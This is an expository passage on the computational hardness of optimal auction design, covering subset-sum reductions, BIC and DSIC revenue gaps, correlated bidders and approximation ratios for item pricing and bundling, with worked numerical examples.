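The linear program for independent items is exponentially large, but that alone doesn't make the problem hard, because there may be a shortcut. Suppose all m items independently take the same two values a < b with the same probabilities. There are 2ᵐ types, but *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (Chen, Matikas and colleagues, 2017) shows that one optimal menu offers each item at price b and all the items together at kb + (m − k)a, for some whole number k between 0 and m. An algorithm therefore only has to find k. For ten items worth 1 or 2 with equal chance, k is 4. The seller charges 2 per item or 14 for all ten and earns about 12.5 on average, compared with 10 from selling the items separately.

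A hardness proof therefore needs a reduction that turns any instance of a problem believed to be intractable into a prior, so that an optimal auction for this prior reveals the answer. The reductions for an additive buyer start from the #P-hard problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 8, the answer is two.

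### Different items with two values each

Daskalakis and colleagues consider one additive buyer who values each item j, independently of the others, at either aⱼ or aⱼ + dⱼ, where dⱼ is the item's gap. The buyer's type is the set S of items she values at the higher amount. Her surplus u(S) is her expected value minus her expected payment when she reports truthfully.

They first simplify the linear program by keeping only the truthfulness constraints between types that differ in one item. In the simplified program, the best mechanism gives every buyer all the items that she values highly. If she has the low value for item j, it gives her that item with probability

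(u(S ∪ {j}) − u(S)) / dⱼ,

since a higher probability would tempt type S ∪ {j} to report S. The surpluses now determine the whole mechanism, including its revenue.

The earlier example with a lottery, where the first item is worth 1 or 2 and the second 1 or 3, shows how this works. Substituting the probabilities into the revenue gives

2.5 + ¼ × [½ u(2,3) − ½ u(2,1) − 1½ u(1,3) − 2½ u(1,1)].

The seller benefits from giving a surplus to the buyer with the highest values, because she can then sell more to the types just below. Giving a surplus to any other type loses her money. But the surplus of type (2,3) can exceed that of type (1,3) by at most 1, the difference between the two possible values of the first item. The seller therefore raises u(2,3) to 1 and leaves the other surpluses at zero. Raising u(2,3) further would require raising u(1,3) too, which would gain ½ per unit from type (2,3)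 but lose 1½ per unit from type (1,3). The revenue is 2.5 + ⅛ = 2.625, and type (2,1) receives the second item with probability (1 − 0)/2 = ½, as in the optimal menu found earlier.

The priors in the hardness proof have the same structure with many more items. The seller gains from giving a surplus, U, only to the type that values every item highly. A type's shortfall is the sum of the gaps of the items for which she has the low value. Once U exceeds a type's shortfall, the seller must also give that type a surplus equal to the difference. Each additional type makes raising U further less profitable, and the optimal U is the shortfall of the type whose addition turns the gain into a loss. Calculating this cutoff directly requires adding up contributions from all the types with smaller shortfalls, and there may be exponentially many. Using the flow form of the dual, Daskalakis and colleagues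 prove that this solution is the unique optimum and that it also satisfies the constraints they had dropped.

The reduction locates the cutoff using the probability that one type receives one item. Take m − 1 ordinary items, whose very large gaps are built from a given list of whole numbers, and one special item with a gap of 1. The large gaps sort the types first by how many ordinary items they value low, and then by the sum of the given numbers for those items. Every item has its high value with the same probability p, and adjusting p moves the cutoff to the k-th set of any chosen size. Because the special item's gap is 1 and all shortfalls are whole numbers, a type that values this item low receives it with probability 1 if her shortfall is at most U and with probability 0 otherwise. We can therefore tell from her allocation whether a particular subset of the given numbers is among the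 k smallest of its size. Repeating this for different k gives the subset's exact rank, and the ranks of a few suitably chosen subsets give the number of subsets whose sum is at most a target.

The optimal mechanism is unique, so by the revelation principle any optimal auction, whatever its format, must give this type the same allocation. Running the auction once is enough to see whether she gets the item. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can find and run an optimal auction in expected polynomial time unless ZPP contains P^#P. ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve without error in expected polynomial time, and P^#P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time if they can get answers to counting problems in a single step. Hardly anyone expects ZPP to contain P^#P.

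The conclusion would not hold for a buyer with unlimited computing power. The seller could ask for her type and then have her prove, through a series of questions and answers, what the optimal auction would give that type and charge for it. A large fine would deter false proofs. By a classic theorem in complexity theory, a seller with ordinary computing power could check such a proof, so the seller could earn the optimal revenue while leaving the computation to the buyer.

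Daskalakis and colleagues also show that the problem is hard when the seller knows the buyer's value for every item but not her budget. Suppose three items are worth 4, 5 and 7. The buyer usually has no budget limit, but with a small probability she values no set of items at more than 10. The optimal mechanism sells everything for 16 to a buyer without the limit. A buyer with the limit gets the first two items for 9, the highest total that doesn't exceed 10. Selling her everything for 10 would earn 1 more from her, but then a buyer without the limit would claim to have it and pay 10 instead of 16. Finding the best set for the buyer with the limit is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

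### Identical items

The proof for additive buyers depends on different items having different gaps, and the problem is easy when the items are identical and have two possible values. Liu and colleagues show that it is hard when identical items can take many values, and in their priors 2m + 2 values are enough for m items. They devised the main steps of the proof, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Pro wrote out the details under their direction.

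Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos proved in 2012 that it is #P-hard to find the best price for a bundle of all the items. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle the general problem, since a different kind of mechanism might earn more and be easier to find. Liu and colleagues therefore construct value distributions for which one of two known bundle prices is optimal among all mechanisms, and deciding which one requires solving a counting problem.

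The construction starts with a prior for which two bundle prices earn the same revenue. Take two items, each worth 1.5 or 2.5 with equal chance. At a price of 3 for the pair, every buyer buys, so the revenue is 3. At a price of 4, everyone buys except the quarter of buyers who value both items at 1.5, so the revenue is 4 × ¾ = 3. The flow used earlier for the values 1 and 2 shows that no mechanism earns more. It gives the lowest type, (1.5, 1.5), a virtual value of 0 for each item, so the bound is the same whether or not that type buys. Choosing between the two prices at random also earns 3. For m items that take the low value with probability p, the same tie occurs when the low value is a = (p⁻ᵐ − 1)/m and the high value is a + 1. The two bundle prices are then ma and ma + 1.

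The next step is to encode a subset-sum counting problem, such as how many subsets of {3, 5} add up to 5. Liu and colleagues build a list with two entries for each number, here 17 and 17 + 3 = 20 for 3, and 51 and 51 + 5 = 56 for 5. Choosing 20 instead of 17 means including 3 in the subset, and choosing 56 instead of 51 means including 5. The base numbers 17 and 51 are far enough apart that two entries can add up to 17 + 51 + 5 = 73 only if they include one from each pair. The subset {5} corresponds to 17 + 56. If we choose two entries in order, with repeats allowed, 8 of the 16 choices add up to at least 73 and 6 add up to at least 74, so 2 add up to exactly 73. Dividing by the 2! possible orders gives one solution. Two such threshold counts are enough to solve any subset-sum counting problem.

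The reduction adds four rare values to the prior, one for each entry in the list. Each is 2, halfway between 1.5 and 2.5, plus or minus a small offset that depends on the entry. For a threshold of 73, the values are about 1.979, 1.982, 2.016 and 2.022. Two of them add up to at least 4 exactly when the corresponding entries add up to at least 73. For each item, each new value has probability η/4, where η is tiny, and the low value becomes correspondingly less likely.

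At a price of 3, every buyer still buys. At a price of 4, the buyers who value at least one item at 2.5 still buy, and so do those with one of the 8 combinations that reach the threshold. The revenue at 4 is therefore

4 × (¾ + 8 × (η/4)²) = 3 + 2η².

If Z combinations reached the threshold, the revenue would be 3 + Zη²/4, so Z can be calculated from the higher price's advantage. The reduction also shifts the values slightly so that the two prices would tie at Z = c + ½, for a chosen whole number c. The lower price then earns more if Z ≤ c, and the higher price earns more if Z ≥ c + 1.

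We still have to prove that no other mechanism can use the rare values to earn more revenue than either price does. We define a mechanism's loss as 3 minus its expected revenue under the original prior. Let z be the probability that the mechanism gives the first item to the lowest type. We compare the mechanism with one that charges 3 with probability z and 4 otherwise.

1. For buyers with the original values, the allocations and payments of the two mechanisms differ by at most a constant times the loss. Except for the lowest type, each type's virtual values are at least ¼, so withholding an item from such a buyer costs revenue in proportion. Relaxing a truthfulness constraint that the flow uses also costs revenue.
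2. Buyers with rare values can imitate those with original values and vice versa, so the mechanism cannot charge them much more than the random choice does. The exception would be a buyer whose total value is just below 4, who is almost indifferent between buying and not buying at that price. The encoding prevents this by keeping every total that misses 4 at least 1/1792 below it.
3. The rare values have such a small probability that the mechanism gains at most a quarter of its loss from them.

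A mechanism with any loss therefore earns less under the new prior than the corresponding random choice between the two prices. For instance, if the seller lowered the price from 4 to 3.99, she would attract buyers whose two rare values add up to 3.998. But these are less than a fraction η² of all buyers, and she would lose 0.01 on each of the three quarters of buyers who would have paid 4. The revenue of the random choice is linear in z, so the best choice is always to charge one of the two prices.

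Every optimal mechanism therefore gives the lowest type both items for certain if Z ≤ c and nothing if Z ≥ c + 1. An algorithm that computes an optimal mechanism could thus be used to check whether Z ≤ c for any c, and binary search would find Z. In the example, Z is between 0 and 16, so at most five checks are needed. For ten items, there are about 10¹³ possible values, and 44 checks are enough. If the algorithm computed the optimal revenue instead, a single calculation with c = 0 would be enough to find Z.

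In these cases the optimal mechanism is to post one price for all the items together, so the difficulty can't come from a complicated menu or from lotteries. The theorem still holds if the seller may use only deterministic mechanisms.

### Menus without lotteries and buyers who want one item

The 2013 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues does not apply to the best deterministic mechanism, because the optimal menus in it contain many lotteries. Chen and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic menu is #P-hard for one additive buyer, even if each item has only two possible values. The problem remains hard even when the seller knows that the best menu consists of a price for each item and a discounted price for the full bundle.

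Their construction also makes two menus earn almost the same revenue. Each of m − 1 ordinary items is worth 1 or, very rarely, a huge amount. A special item is almost always worth σ + α and otherwise σ, with the probabilities chosen so that selling it at either value earns nearly the same. The first menu offers all the items together at the sum of their low values. The second offers each item at its high value, and all the items together at α more than the first menu's price. Under the second menu, a buyer with the low value for the special item buys everything only if she values enough of the ordinary items highly. More than half of them is always enough, but exactly half is enough only if the numbers assigned to those items add up to at least a given target. Comparing the two menus' revenues therefore requires counting the half-sized subsets whose numbers reach the target.

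A deterministic mechanism has to give each item with probability 0 or 1, so Chen and colleagues cannot use linear-programming duality to prove that their menu is optimal. Instead, they drop some of the constraints and show step by step that any other solution can be improved. They also conclude that it is #P-hard to decide whether selling the items separately is the best deterministic mechanism, and #P-hard to decide whether selling only the full bundle is. Therefore, no efficient test can determine when bundling helps, unless #P-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

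*Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* cites a proof that the problem is #P-hard for a unit-demand buyer with three possible values per item. No randomised polynomial-time algorithm can implement the optimal lottery menu unless P^#P equals P^NP, which would make counting solutions essentially no harder than deciding whether one exists. Even with two values per item, the optimal menu for m items may need a number of lotteries that grows like 2ᵐ. If the seller can only post a price for each item, finding the best prices is NP-hard with three values per item, and also for identical items if the number of values can grow with m. Removing lotteries does make the problem easier in one sense, because item pricing is in NP, as Chen and colleagues note, whereas the lottery problem is #P-hard.

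### How much revenue is at stake

These proofs require an algorithm to distinguish between mechanisms whose revenues are extremely close. In the example with the numbers 3 and 5, the construction of Liu and colleagues sets η to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The probability that both items have rare values is then about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the revenues at the two prices can differ by as little as 8 × 10⁻¹⁹, out of a total of 3.

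The difference shrinks very quickly as the number of items grows, because only buyers with rare values for all m items affect the count. For ten items, η is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, and increasing the count by one changes the optimal revenue by at most one part in 10²⁹⁸. The largest possible count would change it by less than one part in 10²⁸⁵. A seller who posted the lower price without calculating anything would earn almost exactly the optimal revenue.

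The difference is larger in the construction of Chen and colleagues, where increasing the count by one changes the revenue by roughly one part in 10⁸⁸ when there are ten ordinary items. It is larger still in the proof by Daskalakis and colleagues. Lowering the top type's surplus U by 1 reverses the answer for the type at the cutoff, because she no longer receives the special item. The revenue falls by less than a fraction 1/(2ᵐ⁻¹C) of the optimum, because each ordinary item's gap is more than 2ᵐ times the sum C of the given numbers, while the special item's gap is 1.

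| Proof | Items | Optimal mechanism | Revenue difference with ten ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Different, two values each | Surplus cutoff, with lotteries | Less than 1 part in 10⁷, if the given numbers are about 1,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | Different, two values each | One of two menus with item prices and a bundle price | About 1 part in 10⁸⁸ |
| Liu and colleagues | Identical, 2m + 2 values | One of two bundle prices | At most 1 part in 10²⁹⁸ |

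The difference in the first row also becomes exponentially small for hard instances, because subset sums are hard to count only when the numbers are large. If the gaps were small whole numbers, there would be few possible shortfalls, and an algorithm could find the cutoff in polynomial time by going through the items one at a time and keeping a running total for each shortfall.

### Exact and approximate answers

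The size of these differences determines which algorithms the theorems rule out. The probabilities and values in the proof by Liu and colleagues are extremely small or precise, but they have only polynomially many digits. An algorithm running in time polynomial in the number of correct digits could therefore calculate the revenue precisely enough to recover the count. A nearly optimal mechanism would also be enough to recover it. If the mechanism's revenue were within a quarter of the difference between the two prices of the optimum, it would have to give the first item to the lowest type with probability at most ¼ or at least ¾, depending on which price was better. The theorem therefore rules out any algorithm that reaches accuracy ε in time polynomial in log(1/ε), unless counting is easy.

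Daskalakis and colleagues say that their hardness theorem leaves open an approximation scheme that runs in time polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε, even for a single additive buyer. To distinguish between the two prices with ten items, such a scheme would need ε of about 10⁻²⁹⁸, and it could take 10²⁹⁸ steps without contradicting the theorem. It could still reach 99% of the optimal revenue quickly.

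Many problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. In the knapsack problem, for example, finding the most valuable set of objects that fits within a weight limit is NP-hard, but rounding the values gives a set within 1% of the best in polynomial time. The same is true of some restricted kinds of auction. Finding the exact best price for a bundle is #P-hard, but Chen and colleagues note that an algorithm can efficiently find a price that earns a 1 − ε fraction of the best revenue. In a partition mechanism, the seller divides the items into groups and sets a price for each group. Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding the best partition mechanism is NP-hard, and also found a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for it.

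Finding the optimal lottery menu for one unit-demand buyer is #P-hard, but the quasi-polynomial scheme of Kothari, Mohan and colleagues achieves a (1 − ε)-approximation for every fixed ε. If a polynomial-time reduction made it #P-hard to earn 99% of the optimum, combining the reduction with this scheme would solve every problem in #P in quasi-polynomial time, so such a hardness result is very unlikely for unit-demand buyers. No comparable scheme is available to rule out such a result for an additive buyer with many different items.

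For a different one-buyer problem, Patrick Briest showed in 2008 that even approximately optimal item prices are hard to find. In that problem, the buyer is unit-demand, her values for different items are correlated, and the input lists every type. The result holds only if the seller can't offer lotteries, because a linear program finds the optimal lottery menu in polynomial time, as Daskalakis and colleagues point out.

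To rule out an approximation scheme for independent items whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε, a reduction would need priors for which a wrong answer loses at least a 1/poly(m) fraction of the revenue. To rule out a PTAS, the loss would have to be a constant fraction. The two proofs based on comparing a pair of known menus are a poor starting point, because a seller can estimate each menu's revenue by drawing random buyers from the prior and averaging their payments. The number of draws grows only polynomially in 1/ε, so the comparison is hard only when the revenues are almost identical. A proof that rules out approximation would need priors for which even a reasonably good menu is hard to find.

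## How do the truthfulness condition and the number of bidders change the difficulty?

With one buyer, as in these hardness proofs, the choice between DSIC and BIC makes no difference. With one item and independent bidders, it doesn't affect the optimal revenue, because Myerson's optimal auction is DSIC. The winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. With at least two bidders and two items, requiring DSIC can reduce the seller's revenue and make the best auction much harder to compute, but bidders don't need to know what the others are likely to report.

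### What DSIC costs the seller

Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, calculated the optimal revenue under both BIC and DSIC for two items and any number of additive bidders, when all values are drawn independently from the same two-value distribution. In the earlier example with two bidders and the values 1 and 2, the optimal revenue is 51/16 ≈ 3.19 under BIC and 25/8 = 3.125 under DSIC, which is 2% lower. Selling the two items only as a bundle earns 45/16 ≈ 2.81.

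The best DSIC auction offers a bidder the pair for 3 if the other bidder reports (1,1). Otherwise each item costs 2, and a bidder who values both items at 2 has priority. The best BIC auction differs in two situations:

- Both bidders report (1,2), or both report (2,1). The DSIC auction sells only the item that they value at 2. The BIC auction also sells the other item, by giving each bidder a ½ chance of getting the pair and charging her 1.50, so the seller earns 3 instead of 2.
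- One bidder reports (2,2) and the other reports (1,2) or (2,1). The bidder who reports (2,2) gets the pair in both auctions, but under BIC she pays 3.75 instead of 4.

There are 16 equally likely combinations of types. The BIC auction earns 1 more in two of them and ¼ less in four, so it earns 1/16 more on average.

The discount is there because a bidder of type (2,2) could report (1,2) and hope for a ½ chance of the pair at 1.50. Her expected gains in the BIC auction are:

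| Other bidder's report | Gain from the truth | Gain from reporting (1,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,2) | ¼ | ½ |
| (2,1) | ¼ | 0 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ⅜ | ⅜ |

On average she gains nothing by lying, so the auction is BIC. But she would lie if she knew that the other bidder had reported (1,2), so it is not DSIC. To make it DSIC, the seller would have to double the discount to ½ whenever the other bidder reports (1,2) or (2,1). That would cost the seller ½ in four combinations and cancel the extra 1 in the other two. Under BIC a discount of ¼ is enough, because the lie (1,2) is profitable only when the other bidder's type is (1,2), and the lie (2,1) only when it is (2,1). She can tell only one of these lies, so the same average gain from truth-telling deters both.

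Yao proves that, in this two-item setting, the optimal BIC and DSIC revenues are equal exactly when selling the items separately is optimal. If each value equals a with probability p and b otherwise, this happens when b is at least a(1 + p)/(1 − p), which is 3 in the example. A gap can also occur when values are not limited to two possibilities. For values spread evenly over the intervals from a to a + 1 and from 2a to 2a + 1, it approaches 2% as a grows. Yao had shown earlier that the optimal BIC revenue for independent additive bidders is at most a constant times the optimal DSIC revenue.

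### Explicit auctions for two possible values

When every value is independently a or b, the optimal BIC and DSIC auctions both have explicit descriptions for any number of bidders and items. The flow of Mertzanidis and Terzoglou gives the BIC auction, and Liu and colleagues found the DSIC auction. Both auctions give each item to a bidder who values it at b, if there is one. The difficulty lies in the items that everyone values at a. Selling them brings in revenue, but also gives a bidder with many high values more reason to pretend that she has fewer.

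Suppose a bidder values r items at b and c items at a, and let R be the number of high values among c + r independent draws. Each of the c low items then has the virtual value

φ(c, r) = a − (b − a) × Pr[R > r] / (c × Pr[R = r]).

Under BIC, r is the number of items that the bidder values at b, and c = m − r. If everyone values an item at a, it goes to the bidder with the highest r, provided that φ(m − r, r) is positive. Under DSIC, r is the number of items that only this bidder values at b, and c is the number of items that everyone values at a. All c of these items go to the bidder with the highest r if φ(c, r) is positive.

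The DSIC auction ignores items that a rival values at b because, once the rivals' reports are fixed, a bidder can get those items only at the full price b. The other c + r items form a separate one-buyer problem. When both bidders in Yao's example report (1,2), each has r = 1 under BIC, and φ(1, 1) = ½, so selling the first item is profitable. Under DSIC, each has r = 0 because neither has a high value for an item that the other values low, and φ(1, 0) = 0, so the seller gains nothing from selling the first item.

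With more items, the DSIC auction offers each bidder a bundle whose price depends on the others' reports. Take four items, each worth a = 1 or b = 2 with equal chance. Bidder 1 values the first three at 2, and bidder 2 values only the third at 2. Bidder 1 can buy any item for 2, or the three items that bidder 2 values at 1 for 4 in total. She buys this bundle, which is worth 5 to her, and the third item for 2. She might try to make the bundle cheaper by overstating her value for an item that a rival values at b, which lowers the rival's count. This saves her at most b − a, but she then pays b for an item that is worth a to her, so she never gains by lying.

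Liu and colleagues use flows to prove that no DSIC auction earns more, even with lotteries. The optimal revenue is

mb(1 − pⁿ) + the average of c × max(φ(c, r), 0),

where r is the highest of the bidders' counts. This average has only polynomially many terms, so an algorithm can compute it quickly. In Yao's example it gives 3 + ⅛ = 25/8.

Mertzanidis and Terzoglou also solve two less symmetric two-item cases under BIC. In one, each bidder has her own probability of a high value, and the same flow works for every bidder. In the other, the bidders are alike but the items differ, and the best flow takes one of seven forms depending on the probabilities and the number of bidders. An efficient formula for any number of different items is very unlikely to exist, since the problem is #P-hard even for one buyer.

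### A menu for every combination of reports

The reduced forms that keep the linear program for BIC small don't help under DSIC. A bidder faces a separate menu for each combination of the others' reports, and the average of these menus doesn't show whether she would gain by lying when she faces a particular one. The seller also can't design the menus one at a time, because the bidders compete for the same items. With two items, ten values per item and ten bidders, each bidder has 100 types and faces 100⁹ = 10¹⁸ menus.

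Symmetry reduces the number of type combinations. If all bidders have the same distribution, only the number of bidders of each type matters. Ten bidders with two items and two values per item have about a million combinations of types, but only 286 remain if we ignore which bidder has which type. Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2012 how to use this symmetry, or symmetry between identical items, to shrink the linear program. But with ten values per item, about 4 × 10¹³ combinations still remain. Symmetry gives a polynomial algorithm for DSIC only if two of the quantities n, m and K are fixed. The table covers additive bidders whose values all come from one distribution.

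| Fixed | Free to grow | Optimal DSIC auction | Optimal BIC auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| n and m | K | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| n and K | m | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| m and K | n | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| n | m and K | #P-hard, already for n = 1 | #P-hard, already for n = 1 |
| m | n and K | Polynomial for m = 1, #P-hard already for m = 2 | Polynomial |
| K | n and m | Explicit for K = 2, no general result for K ≥ 3 | Explicit for K = 2 |

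### Two items and many bidders

Liu and colleagues also developed the hardness result for m = 2, in discussions with GPT-6 Pro, which carried out much of the technical work. For two items, computing the optimal DSIC revenue and constructing an optimal DSIC auction are both #P-hard, even if all bidders and both items share one distribution. Since the BIC optimum can be computed in polynomial time, the stronger truthfulness condition alone makes the problem hard.

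The proof again counts the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target. Each menu has two capacities, y₁ and y₂, which are the highest probabilities with which it offers items 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues construct distributions for which a menu earns at most a constant times y₁ + y₂. The menus that reach this limit all have the same form. Their two capacities are almost equal, and they treat bidders as follows:

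- A bidder with low values for both items gets nothing.
- A bidder who wants both items gets each with a probability equal to its capacity.
- A bidder who wants only one item gets it with a small fraction of that probability. This fraction, her share, depends on her value.

The seller therefore wants the capacities to be as large as possible, and only the supply limits them.

Suppose there are three bidders. Ann wants both items, Beth wants only item 1 and has a share of 0.05, and Carol wants only item 2 and has a share of 0.06. Beth's menu can't depend on her own report, so it must also work if she wants both items. She and Ann would then split what Carol leaves, so the capacities in Beth's menu are only 0.49. Beth gets item 1 with probability 0.05 × 0.49 ≈ 0.025, and Carol gets item 2 with probability about 0.03. Less of item 2 is left than of item 1, and Ann's two capacities are equal,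 so item 2 limits both of them to about 0.97.

As Beth's share grows to 0.06, Ann's capacities hardly change, because item 2 is still scarcer. Beyond 0.06, item 1 is scarcer, and Ann's capacities fall by about half of any further increase in Beth's share. The graph of Ann's capacities has a kink where the two shares are equal. With more bidders, the scarcer item is the one whose takers have the larger total share, so the kink is where the two totals are equal.

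For example, suppose we want to count the pairs among the numbers 3, 5 and 8 that add up to 8. Take four bidders, and let a bidder who wants one item have a share proportional to 1003, 1005 or 1008, depending on her value. Add a special value whose share is proportional to 2000 + R, for an adjustable R. If one rival has the special value and wants item 1, while two others have ordinary values and want item 2, the scarcer item changes when R equals the sum of the two numbers from 3, 5 and 8 that correspond to their values. At R = 8 this happens only for 3 and 5, in either order. Because the offset of 1000 is so large and there are only four bidders, no other kind of combination can switch near R = 8, except the mirror image with the two items exchanged.

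Each switch changes the slope of the optimal revenue, as a function of R, by an amount proportional to the probability of the combination. Liu and colleagues first recode the numbers so that all solutions have the same length and probability. The jump in the slope at the target is then proportional to the number of solutions.

The optimal revenue is an average over all combinations of reports, most of which are unrelated to the target. Near the target, the contributions of these unrelated combinations are polynomials in R of degree less than n, so taking differences n times removes them. For a straight line, for example, f(R − h) − 2f(R) + f(R + h) = 0. The reduction therefore needs the optimal revenue at n + 1 equally spaced values of R, with one below the target, one at it and the rest above. Combining these revenues leaves only the effect of the kink.

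The seller might still earn more with other menus, for instance by giving less to bidders who want one item and using the saved supply to raise capacities elsewhere. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a very high value that occurs with tiny probability. A bidder with this value can submit whichever report has the best chance of winning, so a seller who raises a capacity must leave this bidder a larger gain. That uses up nearly all the extra revenue, and the rest is less than what the seller loses by giving up the original menus.

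The hardness of constructing an optimal auction again needs a separate proof. The reduction uses a single combination of reports, in which two bidders want both items and the others' shares are almost exactly balanced. In every optimal auction, the item that these two bidders have the higher combined probability of getting shows the result of a comparison that depends on the count. A binary search over such comparisons recovers the count.

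### How accurate the revenue must be

Computing the optimal revenue to within an additive error e is also #P-hard if e is part of the input. The reduction needs a very small e because each solution affects the revenue only through a rare combination of reports. For a list of ten numbers, it uses 22 bidders and 86 possible values, and one solution contributes less than 10⁻²¹⁵ to the revenue when no value exceeds 1. As with one buyer, the theorem rules out running times polynomial in the number of digits of e, unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time, but it does not rule out running times polynomial in 1/e.

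Allowing a constant error such as 0.01 makes the problem easier, at least if the auction needs to be only approximately truthful. The seller can round every value down to a multiple of ε, which with two items leaves about (H/ε)² types per bidder, however many bidders there are. She then solves the linear program for the rounded values, using the symmetry between bidders and letting each truthfulness and IR condition fail by up to 2ε. The best DSIC auction for the original values gives a solution to this program, because she can replace each rounded value with a random original value that rounds to it and then run that auction. The program therefore finds an auction that earns at least the optimal DSIC revenue. With the original values, a lie gains at most 4ε and a truthful bidder loses at most 2ε. For fixed H and ε, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows like (H/ε)²,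 so the algorithm isn't polynomial in 1/ε.

### One item and correlated bidders

When the bidders' values are correlated, BIC and DSIC can lead to different revenues even for one item. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal chance, and their values agree with probability 0.8. The higher value averages 1.6, but the best DSIC auction that is IR for every combination of reports earns 1.5. One such auction offers bidder 1 the item at a price of 1 if bidder 2 reports 1, and otherwise sells it at a price of 2 to a bidder who values it at 2.

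If the auction has to be truthful and IR only on average over the other bidder's report, the seller can earn the full 1.6. The seller runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and charges anyone who reports 2 a fee of 0.2. A bidder who reports 1 receives 1/30 if the other also reports 1 and pays 4/30 otherwise. These side payments average zero for a bidder with value 1, because the other bidder has the same value with probability 4/5. A bidder with value 2 who reports 1 loses 0.1 on average from them, which cancels the 0.1 she would otherwise gain by underreporting.

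Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that such schemes extract the bidders' entire value for most correlated priors. But bidders may have to pay even when they lose, and they could walk away. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010), in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, therefore require that no bidder ever pays more than her value for what she receives.

The number of bidders affects how hard it is to find the best deterministic DSIC auction when the input lists every combination of values with its probability. For two bidders, the combinations form a grid, and each point has a weight for each bidder, equal to the extra revenue from letting her win there. A bidder who wins at some value must also win at every higher value, given the same report by her rival. Finding the best auction therefore means finding the heaviest set of choices that don't conflict,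 which is an independent-set problem on a bipartite graph and can be solved in polynomial time. With three or more bidders, the graph is no longer bipartite, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

Allowing lotteries makes the problem easy again. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) uses a linear program to find the best randomised DSIC auction for any number of bidders. The program needs variables only for the listed combinations and those that differ from them in one bidder's report, so its size is polynomial in the length of the list. The paper also proves that any randomised truthful auction for two bidders is equivalent to choosing at random among deterministic truthful ones, so lotteries don't increase revenue in that case. With three bidders this equivalence can fail, and the best randomised auction can earn at least 0.1% more than the best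 deterministic one, but never more than 5/3 times as much.

The linear program of Dobzinski and colleagues also works for several items with additive or unit-demand bidders. This is consistent with the hardness result for two items because the program's input is much longer. Ten independent bidders with 100 types each have 10²⁰ combinations of types, and the program's input must list them all. The input in the hardness result is a single distribution and the number of bidders.

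## How much of the optimal revenue can be guaranteed in polynomial time?

For item-by-item priors, finding the exact optimum is #P-hard even with one buyer. However, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a fixed share of the optimal revenue, regardless of the number of items, using simple mechanisms such as a price for each item or one price for the whole bundle. A mechanism has ratio c if it earns at least 1/c of the optimal revenue for every prior considered, so a smaller ratio is better.

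### Item prices for a unit-demand buyer

For a unit-demand buyer, the seller can price each item and let her choose one. Chawla, Hartline and Kleinberg proposed in 2007 to derive these prices from an imaginary single-item auction with one bidder per item, where bidder j's value has the same distribution as the real buyer's value for item j. Myerson's solution gives the optimal revenue R of this auction and an ironed virtual value for every possible value. The seller then prices item j at its lowest value whose ironed virtual value is at least R/2.

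These prices earn at least R/2. Suppose the imaginary bidders arrive one at a time, in increasing order of price, and the first who can afford her price buys the item. The seller then collects the lowest affordable price. The real buyer also buys whenever she can afford something, and she pays at least that price, so the seller earns at least as much from her.

The expected revenue from the imaginary arrivals equals the winner's expected virtual value, counted as zero if nobody buys. If someone buys with probability q, the part of the winner's virtual value up to T contributes qT. Each bidder finds the item unsold with probability at least 1 − q, and the expected sum of the amounts by which the virtual values exceed T is at least R − T. The part above T therefore contributes at least (1 − q)(R − T). Since R − T = T, the total is at least T.

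If two items are each worth 1 or 2 with equal chance, R is 1.5 and T is 0.75. Only the value 2 has a virtual value above T, so the seller prices both items at 2 and earns 2 × ¾ = 1.5 in expectation.

Lotteries can earn more than R, but Chawla, Malec and Sivan proved in 2010 that they never earn more than 2R, which gives a ratio of 4. This remained the best known ratio for nearly fifteen years, until *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* lowered it to 3. The proof compares the prices directly with an upper bound on the revenue of every lottery menu. This bound combines the revenues of Myerson's auction and a second-price auction among the imaginary bidders, and the threshold T is a third of it. For some priors with many items, prices of this kind earn barely more than half of what the best item prices earn. The best item prices can earn less than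 88% of what the best lottery menu earns.

### Two simple sales for an additive buyer

With an additive buyer, the seller can lose most of the optimal revenue by pricing each item separately or by setting one price for all the items together.

Selling items separately can earn much less than selling them as a bundle when there are many items with widely spread values. Suppose each of 1,000 items is independently worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Pricing an item at any of these four values earns 1 on average, so selling the items separately earns 1,000. Their total value averages 2,500 with a standard deviation of about 70, so selling them all as a bundle for 2,300 earns about 2,290.

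The gap widens slowly if the values keep doubling beyond 8 and the number of items grows. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) proves that selling the items separately always earns at least a fraction 1/(1 + ½ + … + 1/m) of the optimum, which is about 13% for 1,000 items. For some priors, the loss does grow like log m.

Bundling can earn much less than separate sale when the revenue comes from rare high values of very different sizes. In an example by Hart and Nisan, item j is worth Mʲ with probability M⁻ʲ and otherwise nothing. With M = 100 and three items, the possible nonzero values are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Each item sold separately earns 1 in expectation, for a total of 3. A bundle price of 100 collects too little from buyers with higher values, while a price of 1,000,000 excludes buyers with lower values. The best bundle price earns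 only about 1.01. With m items, bundling earns about 1/m of the revenue from separate sale.

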